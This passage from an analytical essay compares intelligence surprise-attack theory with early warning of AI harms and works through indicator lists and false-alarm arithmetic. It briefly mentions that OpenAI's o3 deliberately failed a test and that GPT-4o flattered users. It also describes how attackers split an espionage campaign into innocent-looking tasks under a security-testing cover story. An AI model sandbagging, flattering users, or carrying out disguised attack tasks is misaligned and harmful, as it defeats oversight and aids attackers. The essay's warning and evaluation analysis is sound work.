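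Regulators moved more slowly. On 26 January the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features, including in a report that the law may have required before their launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also opened an investigation in January, and in October it was still deciding whether X had complied with the law.

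The European Union also changed its AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for revising the act did not ban such systems. Member governments and the European Parliament both added a ban during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the surge.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans marketing AI systems intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers can hardly know whether an outcome is reproducible without trying to produce it, so the rule gives them a strong reason to test for it before release.

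However, many of the pictures that caused the outcry may fall outside the ban on intimate images. The ban covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. The ban would probably allow a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, though other laws may still forbid it.

### What tests before release could have shown

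The espionage campaign comes closest to a case where the developer knew about the capability but not the use. Even there, Anthropic had already found attackers using its models, and only the amount of work the AI did by itself was new. A more realistic cyberattack test might have shown this. Testers could have given the model a complete attack, split into innocent-looking jobs with a cover story, and checked whether the model or the company's monitoring stopped it. The result would have been a strategic warning that such a campaign was possible, though it would not have identified the group or the date.

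The standard tests did not cover the ChatGPT behaviour that needed testing. Judging by OpenAI's later results, a broader test would probably have exposed poor responses. But it could not have shown how many people were becoming dependent on ChatGPT, because that was determined by who used it and how they used it over months. OpenAI needed both broader tests and data on use.

A tester could have discovered the danger with Grok in minutes, using one photograph and a one-line request. The demand was also already known. Conger and colleagues mention a website for fake images that hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. But nobody had seen the same abuse on a large social network, free and at this speed. A trial with a small share of users might have given some idea of the scale, although it would have missed the effect of Musk's post. Since xAI had been offering sexual content for months,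 it is unlikely that safeguards were missing because the company didn't know what its model could produce, and more warning would have helped only if it had been willing to act.

All of this became known because the activity passed through a company's service or appeared in public. If GTG-1002 had used a downloaded model, only its victims could have detected the attacks, and they might not have known that AI was involved. Dependence on a downloaded chatbot would show up only in clinics or surveys, if at all, and images would stay hidden until somebody posted them. The EU's regulation makes some allowance for this by treating open-source release as a factor in what a provider can reasonably do about misuse. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but afterward it can't watch how people use their copies or take the copies back.

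## How intelligence estimates deal with surprise

Before most of the famous surprise attacks, somebody on the victim's side had noticed signs of danger. Historians and former analysts have argued for more than sixty years about why such signs so often prompt no response, and the answer affects what to expect from AI evaluations. More tests will help governments and developers if they mainly lack information, but may make little difference if they tend to misread or ignore the information they have.

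### Four explanations of failure

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known explanation of intelligence surprise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American agencies had information that pointed to an attack on Hawaii, but also information that pointed elsewhere. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines as other possible targets. Wohlstetter used "signals" for the reports that foretold the attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant and conflicting material around them. Earlier false alarms had made officials less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. No one had all the signals in one place, because bureaucracy delayed some and secrecy rules held back others.

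In his foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, the economist Thomas Schelling worried more about how few dangers people expected than about how well they read the signals. Stanford University Press' page for the book quotes his warning against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". His warning could apply to a short list of tested domains, although OpenAI at least chose its list by stated criteria and not from habit. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces another passage, in which Schelling describes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling and people who cannot act until they are sure, by which time it is usually too late.

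The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that nobody can eliminate intelligence failure. He blamed the major failures mainly on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who overlook relevant data. He thought the usual remedies either were impractical, because leaders have too little time for them, or created new problems.

An analyst who always reports the worst case will never miss an attack, but leaders will soon stop listening. Giving leaders several competing views protects minority opinions, but it also lets them pick the view they already preferred. Merging agencies brings scattered reports together, but it also removes the rival office that might have caught a mistake. If managers punish analysts for every attack they miss, the analysts will warn about everything. Betts also doubted the value of devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against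 the prevailing view.

After 30 years as a warning analyst, Grabo rejected this pessimism in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). She described warning as a judgement that analysts must reach before they have proof, using evidence that is almost certainly inadequate and contradictory, because tomorrow may be too late. She thought rigorous academic training could make this harder, because researchers learn to wait until they have checked everything.

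Grabo thought poor analysis caused failures more often than poor collection did, and that some apparent gaps in collection began as errors of analysis. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, the United States had reconnaissance forces that could have searched for the Japanese fleet, but commanders did not make full use of them. She also believed that someone had probably been right before every failure, usually in the minority. This is of limited help to a leader, who has to know beforehand which minority to believe, because among enough analysts somebody will hold almost any view.

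Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared intelligence failures with successes, because earlier writers had mostly neglected the successes. He found that defenders' success depended more on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it than on more imagination or better analysis. One success he studied is the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how Navy codebreakers learned to read some Japanese naval messages and concluded that Japan planned to attack Midway. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed them, and American planes sank four Japanese aircraft carriers.

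Two reviews of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* describe his view of Pearl Harbor differently. The review in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that commanders received information and analysis before both Pearl Harbor and Midway but were receptive only before Midway. The Air University Press review reports that Dahl also found a lack of tactical intelligence, and that he disputes the idea that officials had enough information but misunderstood it. The Navy did have general warning. E-International Relations quotes a letter from January 1941, eleven months before the attack, which said that a war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor.

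Dahl's finding may partly reflect which successes become known. When the police stop a bomb plot, there are suspects and a date, so a historian can study the case. But if a general warning leads a government to strengthen its defences and the enemy abandons its attack, few people notice.

### Collection, analysis or response

Dahl emphasizes collection most, Wohlstetter and Grabo analysis, and Betts response. Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, saw a more basic problem in the methods analysts use to infer an adversary's motives and intentions. These writers disagree less than this suggests, since Dahl also thinks leaders must be receptive, and Wohlstetter later wrote that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision.

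The unused reconnaissance before Pearl Harbor shows how a single failure can look like all three, depending on which step a historian blames. Officials thought an attack on Hawaii was unlikely, so they did not search hard for the Japanese fleet. As a result, they had few specific reports, and commanders had little reason to change their minds.

What was missing is easier to identify in the recent AI cases. OpenAI lacked data because it had no standard test for emotional reliance when the problem appeared. The UK AI Security Institute had good data on cyber capability but underestimated how fast that capability would improve. With Grok, the danger was obvious but a response was missing. Of these three problems, only OpenAI's would clearly have been reduced by more tests before release.

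### Threats outside the collection requirements

Intelligence services give their collectors requirements, which are lists of subjects to report on. Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, uses these requirements to distinguish two kinds of surprise in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*. A situational surprise comes from a known threat that analysts thought improbable in the circumstances or at that time. A fundamental surprise is a scenario that nobody had considered possible, and in severe cases it comes from a group or region that was not in the requirements.

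Bar also describes a "streetlight effect", in which an intelligence service asks for information about the threats it knows, and receiving it makes the service more confident that those threats are the ones that matter. AI developers can do the same. A company that tests for cyberattack finds cyber capabilities, hires more cyber specialists and builds better cyber tests, but records nothing about a danger it doesn't test for.

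Bar describes the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a fundamental surprise. American, British, French and Israeli intelligence services did not study Iranian society closely, and relied on SAVAK, the Shah's security service, to judge the strength of the opposition. SAVAK was unlikely to tell foreigners that it was failing at its main task. A government that learns about AI risks only from developers similarly depends on people reporting on their own performance.

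Fundamental surprises also take longer to recover from. An intelligence service already has linguists, informants and experts on the enemy after a situational surprise, but it has to develop them after a fundamental one, and Bar thinks extra money can speed this up only slightly. OpenAI likewise took about six months to announce standard tests for emotional reliance after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, even though it was already studying the subject.

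Some of Bar's own examples blur the distinction. He says 11 September 2001 may count as fundamental because American requirements did not include hijacked airliners used as weapons, yet officials had received a general warning about al-Qaeda. He classes Pearl Harbor as a misreading of signals from a known rival, but recovery was still slow because American signals intelligence had only a handful of Japanese linguists.

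An untested domain is the closest AI equivalent to a subject outside the intelligence requirements, but some untested dangers were foreseen. OpenAI foresaw the risk from persuasion and stopped tracking it, and it left nuclear weapons risks largely to governments. A surprise in either area would not be fundamental by Bar's strict definition, but the practical result could be much the same because the developer would have no recent measurements, no threshold and perhaps no specialists.

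### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter had sent President Truman a memorandum that historians usually quote as giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. If they quote it correctly, the test came less than a year before the earliest date and about four years before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the same memorandum but put the test at least five years ahead of American estimates, which is probably an overestimate.

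The estimate rested mainly on the belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore and would need a long time for stages that the Americans and British had found difficult. Analysts had some evidence against this. They knew that the Soviet Union was mining uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and a defector had revealed in 1945 that Soviet spies were collecting atomic secrets. But they did not yet know how much Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given away, so they could not tell how much time the spying had saved.

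The problem here was largely poor collection, because American analysts could not see inside the Soviet programme. They could still have made better use of their uncertainty. Someone who planned for mid-1950, the earliest date the analysts thought plausible, would have been wrong by only about ten months. For warning, the earliest plausible date often matters more than the most probable one, especially when preparations take years.

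### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

The first Soviet medium-range nuclear missiles had already reached Cuba when American intelligence agencies completed a special estimate on the Soviet military build-up there on 19 September 1962. The agencies recognised that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from putting such missiles on the island, but they judged that it was unlikely to do so because this would break with past Soviet practice and require Moscow to take more risk than it had before.

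In 1962, U.S. intelligence agencies at first had no photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Brenner (2026) writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, analysts relied on precedent, and Brenner warns that an AI system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

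Analysts also discounted refugees' and agents' reports of large missiles, because many earlier reports of this kind had been wrong or had described anti-aircraft missiles. John McCone, then the CIA's director, suspected that the Soviet Union had installed the anti-aircraft missiles to protect something more valuable, but he did not persuade his analysts. A U-2 photographed the nuclear missile sites on 14 October.

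Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He admitted that its conclusion was wrong, but argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made the larger mistake by misjudging how the United States would react. Kent thought no method of estimating could detect that an opponent was about to make a dramatically wrong decision. Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles gives his argument some support.

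Kent's argument defends the forecast better than it defends the warning. It may have been reasonable to think that the Soviet Union would probably not send missiles, but the danger was so great that even a modest chance justified more flights. Grabo makes the same point about 1941, when she thinks a 10% probability of attack would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. Leaders in Moscow may also accept a risk that analysts in Washington would consider foolish. Grabo warns analysts against mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders will behave as the analysts themselves would.

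American intelligence was already familiar with the missiles. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that the surprise was that the Soviet Union dared to send them to Cuba, where they could reach the continental United States. In AI terms, this was closer to a change in use than to a jump in capability, and better measurements of the missiles' range would not have revealed it.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

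As late as 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence considered a war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. Israeli analysts had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These assumptions became known as the *Conceptsia*. Israel had good evidence for them when it adopted them, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had since decided to attack without waiting for the weapons.

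Bar says that Israeli intelligence had ample evidence of the coming attack but interpreted it to fit the assumption. Analysts took the Egyptian movements for an exercise. They also knew that the Soviet Union had begun to evacuate its citizens' families from Egypt and Syria, which was harder to explain as part of an exercise. American intelligence accepted the Israeli reading and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like independent confirmation.

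Grabo recommends Bayes' theorem as a way to make analysts examine each piece of evidence separately. In its simplest form,

$$\text{new odds of attack} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no attack})}.$$

If an army moves the same way for an exercise as for a war, its movements barely change the odds of war. But if an evacuation is ten times as likely before a war as at other times, an analyst who sees one after starting with a 5% chance of war should raise that estimate to about 34%. An analyst who started with 0.1% should raise it to only about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two analysts can agree about the evidence and still give very different warnings when one of them started with a strong assumption that war was unlikely.

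The *Conceptsia* worked like a precursor test. Israel expected Egypt to acquire a particular weapon before going to war, so it watched for that weapon and took its absence as evidence that war was not near. Developers make a similar assumption when they rely on precursor capabilities to warn them of dangerous ones. The assumption may be correct for years and then fail because someone finds another route to the dangerous capability, perhaps with a better harness. Developers therefore need to keep checking whether the danger still depends on the precursor, as well as testing for the precursor itself.

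Israel's leaders also had reasons not to call up the reserves. Doing so would have hurt the economy, and Ikani notes that they feared it might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Even with a better estimate, they might not have fully mobilised in time.

### DeepSeek's R1, 2025

Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many American policymakers assumed that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. American export controls had restricted China's access to the best chips. Most AI researchers were less surprised by R1, and Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the difference on officials' lack of regular contact with researchers in universities and industry.

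They also describe a failure of imagination. DeepSeek's engineers got around the shortage of top chips partly by writing software that exploited the particular features of their hardware. The technique was decades old but had fallen out of favour as computing power got cheaper, and China specialists had not considered that Chinese engineers might return to it. As in 1949, observers underestimated a rival because they expected it to need the same resources and follow the same path.

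The two explanations suggest different remedies. If AI researchers knew what was coming, officials needed better contact with them. If the specialists whom officials consulted had overlooked the software route, more meetings with those specialists would not have helped. The claim that most researchers were not surprised needs some caution, because Langan Riekhof and Lin support it with a discussion among Stanford academics from February 2025, after the release, when it was easy for people to believe they had seen it coming.

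Capability tests at American companies could not have given this warning because those companies were testing their own models. Anyone could test R1 after its release, but that was too late for a warning.

### Three dimensions of warning

Ikani locates warning failures along three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension is whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and the political dimension is whether those people took it seriously. She grades each on a five-point scale from complete failure to full success and applies the scheme to three cases.

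| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the American election of 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as the European Union handled it | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

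The British case is the closest parallel to testing AI systems for a short list of dangers. The government's 2018 risk assessment ranked a pandemic among the top threats, but officials gave pandemic influenza the highest impact score, 5 out of 5, and newly identified infectious diseases only 3. They prepared mainly for influenza. Their plans were a poor fit for COVID-19 because people with influenza are contagious for a shorter time and more often have symptoms, and antiviral drugs for influenza already existed.

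In the American case, intelligence agencies identified Russian hackers in the Democratic Party's network in 2015. An FBI agent called the party's headquarters that September, and the switchboard put him through to a general help desk. The employee who eventually took his warning doubted he was from the FBI. The party did not cooperate fully until June 2016, about a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

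Before the annexation of Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their European colleagues. The warnings reached the highest forum for EU foreign policy, but other officials dismissed the two ministers as hawks, and several countries had close economic ties to Russia.

Leaders can reject a warning and still earn a good political grade from Ikani, provided they judge it on its substance. The grades are Ikani's own judgements, and another reader of the same inquiries might raise or lower several of them by one step. She presents the cases as illustrations, so they cannot show which dimension fails most often.

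Capability evaluations mainly improve the analytical dimension. Under Ikani's scheme, DeepSeek was largely a process failure if Langan Riekhof and Lin are right about the researchers; Grok was largely a political failure. A developer could improve every test it runs without addressing either kind of failure.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts preparing the Cuba estimate had to infer a secret decision from ships, rumours and precedent. A developer can put the same question to its model thousands of times, vary the tools and instructions, and in some cases examine the model's internal workings. Many theories of intelligence failure concern adversaries who hide their intentions, and a model is not always such an adversary. Testers can often determine by experiment whether a model can exploit a known browser flaw. Developers also release new models several times a year, so forecasters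 can learn from their errors much faster than historians of surprise attack can.

This advantage has limits. Some models recognise tests, and OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed one, so a model can behave somewhat like a deceptive opponent. Outsiders rarely have a developer's access, and a government investigating a secret foreign AI project is in much the same position as the CIA was in 1949. People who misuse models also hide their purpose. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing security testing, much as an army might claim that its mobilisation is an exercise.

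Other dangers have no adversary. Nobody planned for people to become dependent on ChatGPT, so there was no plot for an informant to reveal. Dahl's remedy of precise intelligence about a coming attack helps little in such cases, but Schelling's complaint about narrow expectations still applies.

The people who receive the warning are different too. Intelligence analysts usually report to leaders outside their own agency, while a developer's testers often work for the company that will lose money if it delays a model. The testers' warnings reach decision-makers more directly, but those decision-makers have a financial interest in the result. Outside the company, the standard of proof may be the main difficulty. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly observes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while law enforcement officials often set it aside because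 they need a case that will stand up in court. Regulators who must justify their decisions to a judge are probably more like law enforcement officials, and may have to wait for stronger evidence than a developer's own safety team would need.

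## Indicator lists and the cost of false alarms

A regulator who will have to justify a decision in court can settle in advance what evidence would be enough. Intelligence analysts similarly choose indicators in advance. These are observable events that are more likely if a threat is developing than if it is not. American intelligence services developed this method, called indications and warning, early in the Cold War, when they feared another attack like Pearl Harbor. An indicator can be a survey result, a pattern of payments or a test score, so the method can cover changes in both how people use AI and what AI can do.

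### How analysts build a list

To illustrate the steps, suppose a central bank worries that customers will let AI agents move their savings without asking each time. If most of the agents run on the same few models, they might all react to a false rumour in the same way and empty a sound bank within an hour. This danger is outside the tested domains, and it requires no new ability, because an agent that can make one transfer can already contribute to a bank run.

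The central bank's analysts start by writing three scenarios. In the first, AI agents move money without being asked and react in the same way. In the second, agents only advise, and customers approve each transfer. In the third, few customers use agents at all. *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson Associates, advises making scenarios mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the others.

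Next they list what they would expect to see in each scenario, drawing on similar cases where possible. Pherson Associates' list for an illegal drug laboratory includes exhaust fans running in cold weather, covered windows and large purchases of acetone. These signs rarely have an innocent explanation when they appear together, although each one does on its own. The wording also has to be exact enough for two people to agree on whether the event has happened, so the list should say "more than half of a week's transfers within one hour" rather than "unusual withdrawals."

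The analysts then rate how likely each event is under each scenario, on a five-point scale from highly likely to highly unlikely.

| Possible indicator | Agents act unasked and alike | Agents only advise | Few customers use agents | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of a week's transfers fall within one hour | Highly likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Payment systems |
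| Over 5% of customers give an agent standing permission to move money | Highly likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Banks |
| In a test, the leading agents all recommend leaving the same bank after the same rumour | Highly likely | Could appear | Could appear | A testing institute |
| Downloads of financial agents double in a quarter | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | App stores |
| Newspapers write about AI and banking | Highly likely | Highly likely | Likely | Anyone |

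Newspaper articles would appear in every scenario, so the analysts drop them as an indicator. Analysts can easily keep such an indicator by mistake because it fits the feared scenario so well. Pherson Associates lists a fall in reports of gang violence as a sign that one gang dominates an area, but the fall could equally mean that the gangs are breaking up. Shopkeepers all paying protection money to the same gang would be much better evidence of dominance.

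Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, ranks indicators by how observable they are, how well they distinguish scenarios and how early they appear. The last two often conflict. Downloads would rise early but would be weak evidence of what the agents are allowed to do. Bunched transfers would be strong evidence, but by the time they appeared the agents could already cause a run. The analysts might therefore use downloads as a reason to look more closely and bunched transfers as a reason to act.

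Someone must then agree to collect the data for each indicator by a fixed date. If nobody does, a reader may mistake the missing data for good news.

The analysts also need a rule for when to raise the alarm. Pherson Associates shows two approaches. One is a fixed warning line on a chart of a country's foreign reserves. In the other, analysts rated about two dozen signs of political instability in Zambia every quarter, from negligible to strong concern. A fixed line leaves less room for argument once the data arrive, but ratings can include evidence that is hard to count. The central bank might raise the alarm when transfers cluster in two separate weeks of the same quarter. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, an online summary of the technique, adds that agreed criteria can make disagreements less personal.

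Finally, analysts revise the list at regular intervals. Pherson Associates warn that an outdated list can reinforce analysts' biases, encourage them to discard new evidence and make their readers complacent. People being watched may also learn the indicators and adapt, much as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided its attack into tasks that resembled security testing.

How well these methods work is uncertain. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, credits analysts who used indicators with correctly forecasting North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's later intervention, though almost nobody believed them. These analysts must have been a minority, since American intelligence as a whole did not expect the North Korean attack. Grabo spent her career on this method, and a list of its successes doesn't show how often it raised false alarms. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in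 *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found little systematic evaluation of such formal techniques.

### Warning signs proposed for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum held at the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed topics including which warning signs would show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. They thought academic benchmarks were poorly suited to the task.

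The Federation proposed that agencies define advanced AI by what it can do and pair the definitions with observable signposts. It suggested three thresholds: automating significant portions of research and development, operating autonomously for long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Participants also wanted governments to watch for increased bioweapons activity as an early sign that AI was contributing to the spread of such weapons.

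These proposals are a starting point for an indicator list. The Federation does not say how much research counts as "significant", what an observer would see or who would look. Officials using the Federation's wording could argue for months about whether the first signpost had been passed. They could avoid this by choosing a measure in advance, such as the share of a company's research projects that AI completes without human help.

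The usual tests cover the military signpost least, and it depends on how much commanders rely on a system as well as on what the system can do. Forum participants worried about reduced human oversight and shorter decision times. An analyst could turn these concerns into an indicator by recording how long officers have to check an AI system's recommendation before acting on it. Bioweapons activity is already closer to an indicator because it concerns what people do, but a state might expand a weapons programme for reasons unrelated to AI. Analysts would need a second sign, such as evidence that the programme's scientists were using AI models.

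### What an alarm is worth

An indicator of a rare event, like a detector of rare mental health problems among ChatGPT's users, can raise more false alarms than true ones. All the numbers in the rest of this discussion of alarms are invented. Let $b$ be the base rate, the chance that a shift begins in a given quarter before anyone has seen a sign of it. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the chance that the indicator fires if there is a shift, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that it fires if there is none. Written with probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule gives

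$$P(\text{shift} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}.$$

With a base rate of 5%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%,

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.04}{0.135} \approx 30\%.$$

The indicator detects four shifts out of five, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false. If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also fires, the probability of a real shift rises to about 77%. If the second does not fire, the probability falls to about 9%, so analysts should report both the indicators that fired and those that did not.

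The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for most AI shifts.

| Base rate per quarter | After one indicator stays silent | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% | 77% |
| 15% | 3.8% | 59% | 92% |

The hit rate is uncertain too. If an indicator fired before four of five past shifts, its measured hit rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

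Independence is also hard to achieve. One news story about financial agents could raise downloads and prompt more customers to grant permissions in the same week. Suppose the second indicator fires in half of the first one's false alarms and in 90% of its true alarms. Two alarms then mean a 43% chance of a shift, compared with 77% if the indicators were independent. Before counting alarms, analysts should ask whether a single harmless event could have set off all of them.

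Long lists create a further problem. With 20 independent indicators that each have a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quiet quarter is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

On average, two indicators will give false alarms. To bring the 88% down to 10%, the analysts would have to cut each indicator's false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, and they would probably miss many real shifts as a result.

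Requiring several indicators to fire together reduces false alarms. If all 20 indicators concern the same scenario, and the alarm sounds only when at least five fire, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4%. Even if each indicator has a hit rate of only 40%, the combined alarm catches about 95% of shifts. These figures again assume that the indicators are independent, so 20 versions of the same measurement would not have this advantage.

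### When a warning is worth acting on

A 30% chance of a shift may justify one precaution and not another. If a precaution costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$ should the shift occur, it pays on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{L},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the shift. The table applies this rule to the central bank. Each loss is what the precaution would avert on top of the cheaper ones.

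| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted | Worth taking if the probability exceeds | When to take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse a response with the banks | £0.2 million | £10 million | 2% | Before any alarm, at the 5% base rate |
| Have the banks hold extra cash for a quarter | £4 million | £40 million | 10% | After one alarm (30%) |
| Limit instant transfers by agents | £50 million | £100 million | 50% | After two independent alarms (77%) |

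Timing affects $L$. If the banks need six weeks to raise the cash and the run comes in four, the precaution averts no loss, so no probability justifies its cost. The rule also treats losses as averages, which suits an organisation that faces many moderate risks. If the loss would be catastrophic or irreversible, acting at a lower probability is reasonable. When nobody can estimate the loss even roughly, as with mass emotional dependence on chatbots, the formula mainly helps people see which assumption they disagree about.

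### Alarm fatigue, and warnings that prevent their own confirmation

With the invented rates, a single indicator watched for ten years would meet two shifts and 38 quiet quarters on average. It would catch 1.6 of the shifts and raise 3.8 false alarms, so each alarm would mean about a 30% chance of a shift. Alarm fatigue sets in when officials see this record and start ignoring alarms that are still worth acting on. An official who has come to treat that 30% as zero will no longer ask for the extra cash. If officials ignore half the alarms, an indicator that catches 80% of shifts protects against only 40% of them.

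Analysts may react by keeping quiet. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid, lists fear of crying wolf among the barriers to early warning, along with fear of being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus or angering superiors. Analysts can also demand stronger evidence. If this cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% and the hit rate from 80% to 50%, an alarm means a 57% chance of a shift, but the indicator misses half of all shifts. The stricter standard may suit a precaution as expensive as limiting transfers, but it would not suit a rehearsal, because an unnecessary rehearsal does less harm than a missed shift.

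A graded alarm avoids some of this conflict, because the first level triggers only a response that takes few resources. It also helps to tell officials beforehand to expect about four false alarms in ten years, so that they don't mistake the second one for a failure of the warning system.

Successful precautions make an indicator's record look worse than it is. Suppose the central bank acts on every alarm, and its precautions prevent any visible harm in three quarters of the real shifts it catches. On average, visible harm would follow only 0.4 of the 5.4 alarms in ten years. An auditor who counted an alarm as correct only if harm followed would conclude that the indicator was right 7% of the time, when the true figure is 30%, and might recommend abandoning it.

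A better audit would check whether the predicted shift occurred, meaning that customers gave agents standing permission and the agents moved money in unison. This check works when the precaution is extra cash, which protects the banks without changing what the agents do. It works less well for limits on transfers, because they could prevent the shift itself. In that case, the auditor might compare the outcome with that in a similar country that took no precautions, although one such comparison would be weak evidence.

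### Using AI to watch the indicators

Machines can follow far more indicators than people can. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examined how far this could help intelligence services. The study, for Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, drew on a review of recent research and interviews with officials, academics and companies.

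They found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints such as the outbreak of a war. They saw more promise in using AI to draw on more kinds of data when tracking the risk of conflict, and to map possible outcomes immediately after a shock. They compare conflict to a forest fire, where one can monitor the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when somebody will strike a match.

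More specific predictions did not reach as far ahead. Systems that scored a country's instability made forecasts years ahead, those that predicted the outcome of an expected event such as an election made them months ahead, and those that predicted where something would happen made them days to weeks ahead. A long-range score can also be accurate but useless if it only repeats what most policymakers already know, such as that Niger is likely to be less stable than Denmark.

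The main obstacle to forecasting conflict was a shortage of past cases. Weather forecasters have rich data, and even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms. Most collections of conflict data held dozens or at best hundreds of examples, while Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted tens of thousands. The examples also differ by country. Bread prices, for instance, matter more to stability in Egypt than in Nigeria, where oil matters more. Systems trained on such data tend to "fight the last war". A system trained on sudden shifts in AI use would have far fewer cases to learn from, many of them involving products that have since changed.

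The study dates from April 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since, so its judgement of what they can do may be out of date. But better models do not create more historical cases, and tracking more indicators does not remove the problem of false alarms. A system that followed 200 independent indicators, each with a quarterly false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise an average of two false alarms per quiet quarter, the same number as 20 indicators at 10% each. The practical gain may come after the alarms are raised, if the system can quickly gather evidence on each one and leave analysts with the few that survive.

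Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated that the first phase of a full programme, which would put the data in order, might need 40 to 300 people and $10 million to $60 million a year. The second, a collection of models to assist analysts, might cost $240 million to $460 million a year. These figures are very rough because they are based on estimates for new American military space organisations. Balakrishnan and colleagues also cautioned that policymakers who receive an earlier warning may decide it doesn't need their attention yet.

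### Shifts that nobody has imagined

An indicator list covers only the scenarios somebody has written down. Suppose a list includes 60% of the shifts that will occur, and its indicators catch 80% of those, for 48% overall. Raising the hit rate to 95% would bring the total to 57%, but extending the list to cover 80% of shifts instead would bring it to 64%. In practice, nobody knows what share of future shifts a list covers.

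The recent cases suggest that the weakness is less serious than it first appears. People had foreseen some form of each danger before the Grok surge, the espionage campaign and the reports of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, so an analyst could have written a scenario for each. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since the analyst would also have written many scenarios that never happened.

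Each of those extra scenarios brings its own false alarms. Twenty scenarios with one indicator each would produce the 88% chance, already calculated, of at least one false alarm in a quarter. If the alarm for each scenario instead requires both of two independent indicators, that chance drops to about 18%, but the hit rate for each scenario falls from 80% to 64%. A list can therefore be fairly broad without producing too many false alarms, provided that its users accept more misses.

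Some indicators don't require a scenario. An alarm on the number of images Grok posted would have fired during the surge even if nobody had anticipated what the images might contain. It would also fire for a harmless craze for cartoon portraits, so somebody would have to look at the images to tell the difference. An alarm on volume would probably have missed emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which appeared in only a tiny share of messages.

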